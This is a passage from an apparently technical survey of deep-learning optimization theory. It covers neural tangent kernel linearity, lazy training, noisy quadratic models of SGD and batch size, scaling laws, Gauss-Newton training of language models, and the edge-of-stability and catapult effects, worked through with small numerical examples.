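When the steps are very small, a real network's errors obey the same equation, except that K changes as the weights move. Whether the network trains linearly therefore depends on how much K changes. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that K is constant exactly when the output is linear in the weights.

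### Why width makes a network nearly linear

A wider version of the two-weight network shows the mechanism. Give it m pairs of weights and add up their products:

f = (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ)/√m

The weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A sum of m products with random signs has a typical size of √m, so dividing by √m keeps the output near 1 in size at any width. Jacot and colleagues also divide by the square root of the width at each layer, a convention called the NTK parameterization. The kernel is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ², which is close to 2 when m is large. Suppose a run starts with f = 0 and K = 2, and the target is still 1.

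At any width, the linearized network's weights move a total distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to reach the target. A wider network has more weights, so each one moves less, typically 0.05 at m = 100 and 0.005 at m = 10,000.

The second derivatives of f shrink as well. Each weight interacts only with its partner, and the network divides their product by √m, so the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues of ±1/√m. The gradient does not shrink, because its squared length, K, sums contributions from all the pairs. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the linearization is at most half the largest eigenvalue times the squared distance, or 0.25/√m, which is 0.025 at m = 100 and 0.0025 at m = 10,000.

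Liu and colleagues find the same pattern in ordinary networks. In a network with a single number as input, one hidden layer of m neurons and fixed output weights, each hidden weight affects only its own neuron, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is its largest entry, which is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order one. For deep networks, they prove the same 1/√m rate up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and holds within any fixed distance of the starting point.

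Liu and colleagues argue that each weight in a wide network barely moves during training, but the total distance the weights move cannot shrink with width, because the network has to change its output by a fixed amount and its gradient has a bounded length. The error of a linear approximation depends on this total distance, so they object to the common explanation that wide networks behave linearly because their weights barely move. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, came to the same distinction while checking the theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. If one measures movement by the weights of the neuron that moves furthest, the corresponding bound on the second derivative grows as the square root of the width, and the usual Taylor argument fails. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, the argument works and gives an error of order 1/√width.

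Lee and colleagues proved that this rate holds throughout training. With high probability over the random initial weights, the outputs of the real and linearized networks on any input of length up to 1 never differ by more than a constant times 1/√n, where n is the width. The theorem assumes squared loss, a fixed dataset size as the width grows, and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalues. It also requires a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. This is slightly stricter than the stability limit of 2/λ_max. In the example with two similar inputs, the two limits are 1 and 1.05.

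Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, obtained a similar rate for the distribution of outputs over random initializations. In the infinite-width limit, that distribution is Gaussian, with a known mean and variance at every moment of training. They showed that when the outputs of a network of width n are paired as closely as possible with draws from the Gaussian, the mean squared difference is at most of order (log n)/n. The typical difference is therefore again at most about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

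The kernel can change even less than these bounds allow. In the widened network, K² − 4f²/m stays constant when the steps are very small. By the time the output reaches 1, K has grown by 41% for m = 1, 0.5% for m = 100 and 0.005% for m = 10,000. The growth falls as 1/m rather than 1/√m because pairs with positive and negative products nearly cancel. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits and found that, after 131,072 steps, the change in the kernel also scaled closer to 1/n than to 1/√n. A finite network's starting kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n, so they predicted training more accurately with the network's own starting kernel than with the infinite-width one.

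The output layer also has to be linear. If a nonlinear function φ acts on the output, the second derivative of φ(f) contains the term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of f. Since ∇f keeps its size as the network gets wider, so does this term. Liu and colleagues show that the kernel then changes by an amount of order one even at infinite width, although each weight still moves very little. A single narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has the same effect, even if that layer is linear.

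### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the cause is the scale of the output and not width as such. They introduced the term lazy training for runs in which a model stays close to its linearization until training stops. To find out when this happens, they compare two effects of one small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's first derivative. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the derivative has changed much. For squared loss, this holds when

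κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is far below 1 at the start. The ratio multiplies the output error by the size of the second derivative and divides by the squared size of the first. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training, but they note that it isn't necessary.

Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the fraction ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖² falls as 1/α. If the output starts at zero, the initial error does not change, so κ also falls as 1/α. Any smooth model can therefore become lazy, including one with only two weights. Take f = αuv, starting from u = √2 and v = 0. With α = 1, κ is 0.5. With α = 100, κ is 0.005 and the kernel grows by 0.005%, both the same as in the widened network with 10,000 pairs. To fit the target, v only has to move from 0 to about 0.007. The sharpness is now about 20,000, so the learning rate must be below 0.0001.

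Widening a network makes training lazy only if the output is scaled appropriately. If the widened network divides its sum by m instead of √m, the first derivative shrinks as well, so κ is 0.5 and the kernel grows by 41% at every width. Chizat and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer networks that multiply the sum over m neurons by some factor. With a factor of 1/√m, the expected κ falls to zero as m grows, but with 1/m, their bound on it does not. Larger starting weights can also make training lazy. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, making every starting weight ten times larger multiplies the output by 100, and training becomes lazier provided that the outputs still start near zero.

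Liu and colleagues reply that rescaling does not explain the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied. Those networks start with outputs of order one, not zero, and are not multiplied by a large constant. Multiplying a model by α is equivalent to dividing its targets by α, which makes the first factor in κ small. In a standard wide network, that factor stays of order one and the second derivative shrinks instead.

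The two accounts agree on the mathematics but differ over what to call the cause. Width makes κ small only when combined with the factor 1/√m, which is a choice of output scale. But a large output scale can make almost any model lazy, while the shrinking second derivative depends on having many neurons and a linear output. κ is more useful than width alone for predicting whether a given network will train linearly, because it depends on both the output scale and the second derivative.

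Chizat and colleagues also bound how far lazy training departs from linear training over time. For a fixed training time and an output that starts at zero, the gap between the two models' outputs is of order 1/α, and the loss need not be convex. To extend the bound to unlimited training time, they assume that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount at every output, which is true of squared error but not of cross-entropy.

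### Cross-entropy and growing outputs

With two classes and one output z, signed so that positive values favour the right answer, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is 0.01 at z = 4.6 and 0.0001 at z = 9.2, and it approaches zero only as z goes to infinity. A network that classifies its whole training set correctly can therefore always lower its loss by increasing its outputs. Because the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has bounded length near the initial weights, the weights must eventually move beyond any fixed distance from their starting point as the outputs keep growing, and the guarantee of near-linearity then no longer applies.

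Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that at every finite width the kernel eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit during training. They studied fully connected and residual networks trained on two classes with very small steps. Their proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above some positive number, so the training errors would all go to zero and the outputs to infinity. But in these networks the kernel has to grow if the outputs do, so it could not stay close to the limit.

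The theorem gives little information about when the kernel departs from its limit or by how much. It guarantees a departure of at least λ_min/(2N²), where N is the number of training examples and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. For 1,000 examples and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1, that is only 0.00000005. The departure was easy to see in the experiment, where a four-layer network of width 500 was trained to tell odd from even digits and the kernel values kept growing over 100,000 passes through the data. Whether they would grow without bound remains open.

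A wide network can stay close to its linear model for a very long time. The relation between K and f in the widened network also holds for cross-entropy. Starting from f = 0 and K = 2, the kernel K doubles only when the output f reaches √(3m). For m = 100 that is 17.3, where the loss is already 0.00000003. Networks with many training examples can leave the linear regime much earlier, because their weights have to move further to fit all the examples. Lee and colleagues observed that, under cross-entropy, the gap between the network and its linear model grows much larger late in training if the two have already separated before the outputs begin to grow steadily.

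*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proved that penalizing the weights' distance from their starting point restores the linear regime. The penalty added to the loss is ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting point and β is any positive constant. The proof splits the Hessian of the penalized loss into three parts. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the error-weighted term is at most of order 1/√n for a network of width n, and the penalty adds β to every eigenvalue. In a wide enough network, every eigenvalue is therefore at least β/2. The gradient then decays exponentially, so the weights move only a finite distance, and the gap to the linearized network stays of order 1/√n for all time. Both 1/√n bounds ignore logarithmic factors. A weaker penalty lets the weights move further, so the network has to be wider.

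Plenk and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a penalty if the targets give every class some probability, a practice called label smoothing. For two classes with target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest at an output of 2.2, so training does not push the output to grow without limit. They treat the function that turns scores into probabilities as part of the loss, which keeps the network's output layer linear.

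They then repeated the odd-and-even experiment. With ordinary labels, the kernel kept growing as before. With label smoothing, it stabilized, but only after changing noticeably, and with β = 0.01 it hardly changed. The theorem does not cover standard weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their starting values. Plenk and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Aitor Lewkowycz and Guy Gur-Ari that, in the infinite-width limit, this kind of decay eventually drives the network's output to zero.

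### Convergence proofs and predictions for new data

The linear view was most useful for proving that gradient descent can solve a non-convex problem. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so training could stop at a poor local minimum. But squared error is convex in the outputs, and if K has no zero eigenvalue, a small change in the weights can always reduce any remaining error. Jacot and colleagues proved that the infinite-width kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer meets this condition for distinct inputs of equal length, if the activation function isn't a polynomial.

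For a finite network the argument looks circular. The error decays exponentially if the kernel stays near its starting value, and the kernel stays there if the weights don't move far, but the bound on how far they move assumes that the error decays. Zhu's proof avoids this circularity by considering the first moment at which the kernel has changed too much. Until that moment the error has been decaying, so the weights can have moved only a limited distance. In a wide enough network, that distance is too short to change the kernel that much, so the kernel stays near its starting value throughout training.

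Simon Du, Sanjeev Arora and their colleagues proved convergence for wide two-layer ReLU networks in 2019, and other groups extended the result to deep networks, as Mosig García and colleagues summarize. Chizat and colleagues note that when a model has too few weights to fit the data, lazy training generally finds only a local minimum, and there may be better solutions further from the initial weights.

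Zhu's version also shows how much width such a proof can require. It covers two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded activation and guarantees that the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λt/2), where t is training time and λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel at the start. The required width grows roughly as N⁴/λ⁴. For 16 training points with eight coordinates each, it is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, so the guarantee doesn't cover any network that anyone has trained. That width is sufficient for the proof, but real networks can behave linearly at much smaller widths. Lee and colleagues found close agreement with the linear model at a width of 2,048 on 256 images.

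The linear view also made predictions on new data easier to study. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how theorists replace a sufficiently wide network with kernel regression and analyse the errors of that method. One error bound, which *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) credits to Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu, grows with the square root of yᵀK⁻¹y/N. In the example with two similar inputs, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.05 if both have the label 1, and 20 if the labels are 1 and −1. The bound is much lower when similar inputs have similar labels.

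Convergence does not depend on linearity, however. Liu and colleagues constructed wide networks with a nonlinear output layer, in which the kernel changes substantially during training, and proved that gradient descent still reaches a global minimum. The kernel can change as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. A network that fits its training data perfectly may therefore have trained far from the linear regime.

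## The view that training is a chain of local quadratic problems

A network can move far from its starting weights during training while staying close, at every stage, to an expansion around its recent weights. Meterez and colleagues describe language-model pretraining this way, as a sequence of quadratic problems. They make a new expansion around a checkpoint at every tenth of the run, and late in training such an expansion can track the real run for up to a tenth of the total tokens. Unlike lazy training, this view allows for feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially, because the kernel and the Hessian may differ from one quadratic to the next.

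An older argument for studying quadratics is that they are a useful first test of an algorithm. *The Linearization Principle*, a 2018 blog post by Recht, argued that an algorithm that misbehaves on linear models will misbehave on complicated ones too. A linear model's squared-error loss is exactly quadratic, so for that loss the principle amounts to testing algorithms on quadratics first. Recht compares an algorithm that fails the test to a supposed solver for a hard logic problem that takes exponential time on an easy special case. In Recht's view, an algorithm must pass the test to be broadly useful, but passing does not guarantee that it will be.

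In one of Recht's examples, he and several collaborators constructed linear problems, with more weights than training examples, on which gradient descent predicts new data perfectly and Adam does no better than guessing. Variants of Adam have nevertheless become standard for language models. A failure on a linear problem shows what can go wrong, but how much it matters depends on whether real problems resemble the constructed one.

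### Noisy gradient descent, one direction at a time

Take one eigenvector of the Hessian, with curvature h, and let x be the distance from the minimum along it. A minibatch of B examples gives the gradient hx plus a random error ξ with mean zero and variance c/B, where c is the variance for a single example. One step of gradient descent is then

x ← (1 − ηh)x − ηξ

The error is independent of x, so squaring both sides and averaging gives

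E[x²] ← (1 − ηh)² E[x²] + η²c/B

The first term shrinks the old squared distance and the second adds new noise. They balance when the expected loss, ½h E[x²], equals

ηc / (2B(2 − ηh))

The noise floor is the expected loss at which SGD levels off because of gradient noise. Each step multiplies the gap between the expected loss and this floor by (1 − ηh)², where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. A higher learning rate (up to 1/h) closes the gap faster but also raises the floor.

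The conflict becomes serious with two directions. In this example, the curvature and the noise variance are both 1 in one direction and both 0.01 in the other, and the loss starts at 0.5 in each direction. The table gives the expected loss after 500 steps with a batch size of 1.

| Learning rate | Steep direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.167 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
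| 0.05 throughout | 0.013 | 0.303 | 0.32 |
| 0.27 throughout (best constant rate) | 0.078 | 0.034 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 for 450 steps, then 0.05 for 50 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, the steep direction reaches its loss floor within a few steps. At 0.05, that floor is low, but the flat direction still has 61% of its starting loss. Decaying the rate avoids this tradeoff because many large steps reduce the loss in the flat direction, and a few small steps at the end remove the noise in the steep one. The total loss is still 0.17 at step 450, and nearly all the visible improvement after that comes during the decay, although the flat direction made its progress much earlier.

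Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used the same calculation with 10,000 directions to predict how real networks would behave. They set the i-th curvature to 1/i, which is close to the power law that Meterez and colleagues later measured for the Gauss-Newton matrix, and set the noise variance in each direction equal to the curvature. They searched for the best learning-rate schedule made of 50 constant pieces. At small batch sizes, the best schedule kept the rate high for most of the run and then reduced it roughly exponentially, much as practitioners do. This schedule came close to the lowest loss that any method could reach with the same number of examples. At large batch sizes, no schedule improved on a constant rate.

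### Batch size, momentum and averaging

The floor depends on η/B when ηh is small, so doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the floor unchanged and halves the number of steps. This works until η approaches the stability limit of the steepest direction. The batch size at that point is called the critical batch size. Beyond it, larger batches still reduce the noise but no longer allow a higher learning rate. In the two-direction example, a batch size of 10 at a constant rate of 0.5 reaches the same total loss of 0.02 as the decaying schedule, but uses ten times as much data.

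Momentum replaces the gradient g with a running sum m, updated by m ← μm + g, and moves the weights by −ηm. At small learning rates this is nearly the same as plain gradient descent with a rate of η/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, training goes ten times faster and the floor is about ten times higher, as if η had been raised tenfold. The model therefore predicts no benefit from momentum at small batch sizes, where noise limits the learning rate. Momentum can help at large batch sizes, where stability is the limit, because μ = 0.9 raises the largest stable value of η/(1 − μ) from 2/h to 38/h.

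Averaging the weights lowers the floor. This method keeps a second copy of the weights, moves it a small fraction of the way toward the current weights after every step, and uses the copy for predictions. With a fraction of 1% and η = 0.5, the floor in the steep direction falls from 0.167 to 0.0025 because the side-to-side swings cancel. The average lags behind in the flat direction, which almost triples the loss there, but the total loss after 500 steps is about 0.015, slightly lower than with decay. Larger batches also lower the floor, so averaging should matter less as the batch size grows.

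The model also covers preconditioning. Dividing the gradient in each direction by its curvature, as Newton's method does, makes every direction converge at the same rate, but it amplifies the noise in flat directions. Preconditioning should therefore help most when batches are large, because the gradient is then less noisy.

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on five architectures, four for classifying images and one small transformer for language. For each batch size, they tuned the settings separately and counted the steps each optimizer needed to reach a target. Momentum gave no advantage below the critical batch size of plain gradient descent, but a clear one above it. K-FAC, an optimizer that approximates the curvature of each layer, had the largest critical batch size in every case. Averaging helped at small batch sizes in the two networks they tried it on. These results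 agree well with the model, but it predicted only which optimizer would need the fewest steps and at roughly what batch sizes, not the number of steps. For one of the residual networks, the gaps between optimizers shrank considerably when the target was accuracy on the training set instead of on held-out data.

Newer work uses the quadratic model to explain why advice about optimizers often fails to transfer. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, prove that on some two-direction quadratics, plain gradient descent beats Newton's method at a batch size of 1 but loses to it when one batch contains all the data, even when each method uses its best learning rate and momentum. With all the data in one batch, there is only one step. Newton's method can use it to get almost to the minimum in both directions, while gradient descent has to use the same learning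 rate for two different curvatures. They found a similar reversal in language models trained on about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system, was the best of five optimizers with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million, it fell to third, behind Shampoo, the older method from which it takes those coordinates.

They also looked for the directions responsible. Starting from checkpoints of a run with batches of 128,000 tokens, they made the batch 16 times larger and the learning rate 4 times larger, following a common square-root rule. The loss over the next 8% of training was higher than without the change. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of that increase for most starting points, whereas keeping them in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the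 end of training.

The noisy quadratic gives a possible explanation, at least for optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient, as Muon roughly does in one dimension. Where noise dominates, a larger batch makes the sign right more often, and the average step grows as √B. Where curvature dominates, the sign is already right almost every time, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to B to make up for the smaller number of steps. The square-root rule therefore raises the learning rate too little in steep directions. This is compatible with the finding that most of the remaining loss lies along flat directions, since the experiment measured how changing the batch size affected the loss, not how much loss remained to be removed. However, Dang and colleagues chose the directions by curvature alone and did not measure the noise in them.

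These calculations all assume additive noise whose size does not depend on the weights. In a real network the curvature also varies from one minibatch to the next, so the noise grows with the distance from the minimum. The additive model diverges only when ηh exceeds 2, whatever the batch size, so it is not a reliable guide to how small a batch can safely be.

### Scaling laws from power-law spectra

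The same arithmetic can produce scaling laws, the empirical rules that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size and training time. Gradient descent has mostly converged along direction i once ηtλᵢ passes 1, where t is the number of steps and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If λᵢ is proportional to i^−α, the number of converged directions grows as t^(1/α). Suppose also that the loss to be removed along direction i is proportional to i^−β. Theorists call β the source exponent.

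If β is above 1, the loss remaining in the unfinished directions falls as t^(−(β−1)/α). A model that can learn only the first N directions has a further loss proportional to N^(−(β−1)). With α = 1 and β = 1.5, ten times as many steps would divide the first term by about 3.2, and ten times as many weights would divide the second by the same factor. Adding a constant for the unpredictability of text gives the formula that the 2022 Chinchilla study fitted to language models.

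Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out the full problem for a linear model that sees random mixtures of its inputs and each example only once. Two more terms appear, one from minibatch noise and one from the mixing, which spreads part of the important features over many slow directions. The two exponents determine which terms dominate, and Paquette and colleagues divide the possibilities into four main phases. In two of these phases, noise affects the best trade-off between model size and training time, so a different optimizer could change the scaling law itself. They also warn that the exponents were still drifting in the largest simulations they could run in a day on one GPU, which is a reason for caution about exponents fitted to real models.

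The theory gives no power law when β is below 1, and Meterez and colleagues' measurements all correspond to β below 1. The slow decline they measured for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix corresponds to a β of 0.1 to 0.2. For the preconditioned Hessian, β was 0.3 to 0.6. With 100 million directions, minimizing the loss along the steepest 1% removes more than 99.9% of the total loss when β is 1.5, but about 2% when β is 0.15.

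For β below 1, theory predicts that what remains of the initial error eventually decays exponentially, after which minibatch noise dominates the loss. With averaging, the noise contribution falls as 1/T, where T is the amount of training. Meterez and colleagues fitted their tuned runs with a constant plus a power of T and found an exponent close to −1 in nearly all of them. This supports their reading only weakly, because the constant is a free parameter. A more basic difficulty is that scaling theories assume a source exponent for the start of training, but by the end, training has already removed much of the loss along the steep directions, which by itself makes the remaining loss look more evenly spread.

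A quadratic model with a source exponent above 1 can still predict real losses well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fitted one noisy quadratic to the final losses of many small language models and used it to predict the losses of runs with up to about 1,000 times as much compute. The quadratic's mean squared error on the logarithm of the loss was about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. The quadratic could also predict the effect of batch size, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't include. The fitted source exponent was 1.12 for models trained with Adam.

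This does not refute the local measurement. It is good evidence that quadratics can forecast losses, but much weaker evidence about the landscape. Li and Maddison required the exponent to be above 1 because their quadratic has infinitely many directions and its loss would otherwise be infinite. They also fitted a single quadratic to whole runs, so its curvatures are summary parameters and need not match the Hessian at any checkpoint. For small batches, they had to correct the learning rate as the weights grew, and their model was more sensitive to the initial learning rate than real networks were.

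### Training with full Gauss-Newton steps

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested this view more directly in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* by training transformers of 45 and 150 million parameters on a chain of local quadratics. Each run began with a short AdamW warm-up. At each step after that, they built the Gauss-Newton quadratic around the current weights θ and moved toward its minimum, θ − G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. They could not form G, so they ran Muon on the quadratic for many small inner steps. A line search on the true loss then set how far they moved in the resulting direction.

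The Gauss-Newton method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps when batches were so large that bigger ones would no longer have helped. SOAP took 292 steps, and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. Another experiment fixed the training budget at 3 billion tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton had only 20 steps and still reached 3.45. AdamW ended above 4.4 at the same batch size, and needed batches a hundred times smaller to reach 3.4. But at batch sizes up to 4 million tokens, Gauss-Newton was no better than SOAP, as one would expect from the noisy quadratic model.

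After the warm-up, twenty successive quadratic problems were enough for most of the pretraining of a small language model. The small number of quadratics did not reduce computing time. At the largest batch sizes, each step contains hundreds of inner Muon steps that have to run one after another, and the implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

Abreu and colleagues also tried a variant that linearizes the network but keeps the cross-entropy loss. It performed about the same as the quadratic version, so they conclude that fast progress does not require the higher derivatives of the loss function. That seems right, except that the quadratic version was unstable without the line search and the variant did not need one, so the full step to the quadratic's minimum was often too long. The comparison also cannot show how much linearizing the network hurts performance, since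 both versions linearize it.

A third version treated each layer separately and ignored curvature between layers. It needed 78 steps, only 1.4 times as many as the full method. This is surprising given how much of the Hessian lies in cross-layer blocks, and it suggests that much of the curvature matters little for choosing a good step.

### Curvature that changes during training

Whether training can be described as a chain of local quadratic problems depends on which quadratic is used. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that some negative curvature persists throughout language-model pretraining, so a quadratic built on the full Hessian diverges at every learning rate, even though the real run remains stable. The Gauss-Newton quadratic avoids this problem, but it omits the Hessian's error-weighted term.

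Both quadratics have constant curvature, so they cannot represent how the curvature of the real loss changes. In the two-weight network, the stability limit on the learning rate almost triples between u = v = 1.5 and the minimum at u = v = 1, but a quadratic built at the first point has the same limit everywhere. Because one quadratic cannot supply the curvature for the next, each quadratic in the chain has to be built from a checkpoint of the real run.

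The optimizer itself affects the curvature of the loss. Minibatch noise tends to push training toward flatter regions, and Meterez and colleagues point out that a quadratic cannot capture this effect. They infer that the effect is weak late in training because their expansions agree well with actual training by then. But they also saw the curvature rise again as the learning rate decayed, and their expansions did poorly early in training and throughout runs with a constant learning rate. Explaining why the curvature rises or falls requires at least the third derivative of the loss, which is zero for any quadratic.

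## The view that higher-order terms steer training

Under the local quadratic model, full-batch gradient descent diverges if the sharpness stays above 2/η. If the sharpness is just 1% above this threshold, each step multiplies the swing along the sharpest direction by 1.02, so it grows 7 times larger after 100 steps and 400 million times larger after 1,000. Yet real networks can train for thousands of steps at or just above the threshold. Several groups have concluded that the third derivative of the loss largely determines the path training takes.

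### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness throughout full-batch gradient descent. Their main example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 2/600, the threshold is 600. The sharpness rose throughout the run, apart from a brief dip at the start, but the network reached 99% training accuracy before the sharpness got to 600. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

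At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The quadratic model fails from that point, because the swings stayed bounded instead of continuing to grow. The sharpness hovered around 200, and the loss kept falling over longer spans.

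The learning rate had been keeping the sharpness from rising further. When it was cut to 2/300 after 6,000 steps of training at η = 2/200, the sharpness started to climb at once and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

They found the same pattern in eleven architectures, with squared error and with cross-entropy, and in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. With cross-entropy, the sharpness was a little further above the threshold, and it usually dropped near the end of training, when confident predictions shrink the Gauss-Newton matrix.

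A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability, but training then takes many more steps. Cohen and colleagues computed the gradient flow, the path that gradient descent follows in the limit of infinitely small steps, for a standard image network, a VGG with batch normalization. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along this path, so staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues also tried the textbook rule of resetting the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step. It did clearly worse than a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

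Adam behaves similarly in full-batch training. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian rose to the 38/η limit and stayed there. That limit assumes fixed per-weight step sizes, yet it held even at settings where the step sizes adapted quickly. Unlike with plain gradient descent, however, the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. Gradient descent cannot stay in a region where the sharpness is well above 2/η, whereas Adam can move into steeper regions by shrinking its steps along the steep directions.

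These are full-batch results, and small minibatches tend to keep the sharpness lower, often without a fixed value at which it settles.

### The catapult effect

Training can also start above the threshold. The quadratic model then predicts divergence from the first step, but Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that networks often recover through what they called the catapult effect. The loss first grows exponentially while the curvature falls, and once the curvature is low enough, training converges to a flatter minimum.

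They derived it exactly for the widened network with m pairs of weights, using one training example and a target of 0. One step of gradient descent changes its output f and kernel K as follows:

f ← (1 − ηK + η²f²/m) f

K ← K − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηK)

If m is infinite, the terms with m in the denominator vanish, K is constant, and f diverges when η is above 2/K. If m is finite, f also grows at first when η is above 2/K, but once f² is comparable to m, those terms make K start to fall quickly, provided that ηK is below 4. K keeps falling until it is below 2/η, and then f can shrink to zero. If K₀ is the initial kernel, training is therefore lazy at learning rates below 2/K₀, catapults between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀, and diverges above 4/K₀.

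With m = 1,000, f = 1 and K = 2, the two limits are η = 1 and η = 2. When the network is trained at η = 1.5, the output changes sign and roughly doubles in size at each of the first few steps. At the fifth step it is −19, and the loss has risen from 0.5 to 185. K then drops sharply and ends at about 0.12, far below 1.33, the upper limit for stability at η = 1.5.

Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the three ranges in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error. The upper limit depended mainly on the activation function and was about 12/K₀ for ReLU networks. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy in the catapult range. They link this to the flatter minima, but flatness alone is a doubtful explanation, because in the two-weight network all the minima on uv = 1 have the same output, whatever their sharpness.

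The theorems about wide networks require a learning rate below about 2/K₀, so the catapult does not contradict them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* that the catapult range of learning rates need not shrink as the network gets wider. Wider networks travel further during a catapult, so they leave the region around the initial weights where the linearization is accurate.

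Zhu and colleagues also studied how much nonlinearity a catapult needs. A linearized network cannot catapult because its kernel is constant, so they kept one more term and expanded the output to second order in the weights. They proved that this quadratic model of a two-layer ReLU network catapults when trained on a single example, and extended the analysis to several one-dimensional examples. In experiments on images, speech and text, both the quadratic model and real networks predicted new data better after a catapult.

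Zhu and colleagues expand the output to second order, whereas the local quadratic model expands the loss, so their result does not support that model. Squaring an output that is quadratic in the weights gives a loss of fourth degree. The local quadratic model has constant curvature, so it cannot produce a catapult. The two-weight network's output, uv, is exactly quadratic, so a second-order expansion of the output reproduces the network perfectly, while a quadratic expansion of the loss does not.

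### A catapult with two weights

With η = 0.8, the threshold in the two-weight network is 2.5. If training starts at u = 2.05 and v = 0.5, the output is 1.025 and the loss is only 0.0003, so training is almost finished. But the nearby minimum, at about (2.047, 0.488), has a sharpness of 4.43.

The updates are u ← u − ηrv and v ← v − ηru, where r = uv − 1 is the error. Squaring both and subtracting cancels the cross terms and leaves

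u² − v² ← (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

In the limit of small steps, u² − v² is constant. Each step changes it by a fraction η²r², and a run of fixed length (η times the number of steps) takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total change is of order η. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², gradient flow that starts with u² − v² = c and reaches uv = 1 stops at a minimum with sharpness √(c² + 4). For the starting point used here, that sharpness is 4.43. With large steps, each error changes u² − v² and therefore the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach, which the last column of the table shows.

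| Step | u | v | Error r | Loss | u² − v² | Sharpness of that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.050 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| 2 | 2.063 | 0.563 | 0.161 | 0.013 | 3.94 | 4.42 |
| 4 | 2.088 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1.342 | −0.691 | −1.927 | 1.857 | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 0.278 | 1.379 | −0.617 | 0.190 | −1.82 | 2.71 |
| 7 | 0.958 | 1.516 | 0.453 | 0.103 | −1.38 | 2.43 |
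| 10 | 0.681 | 1.195 | −0.186 | 0.017 | −0.96 | 2.22 |
| End | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.92 | 2.20 |

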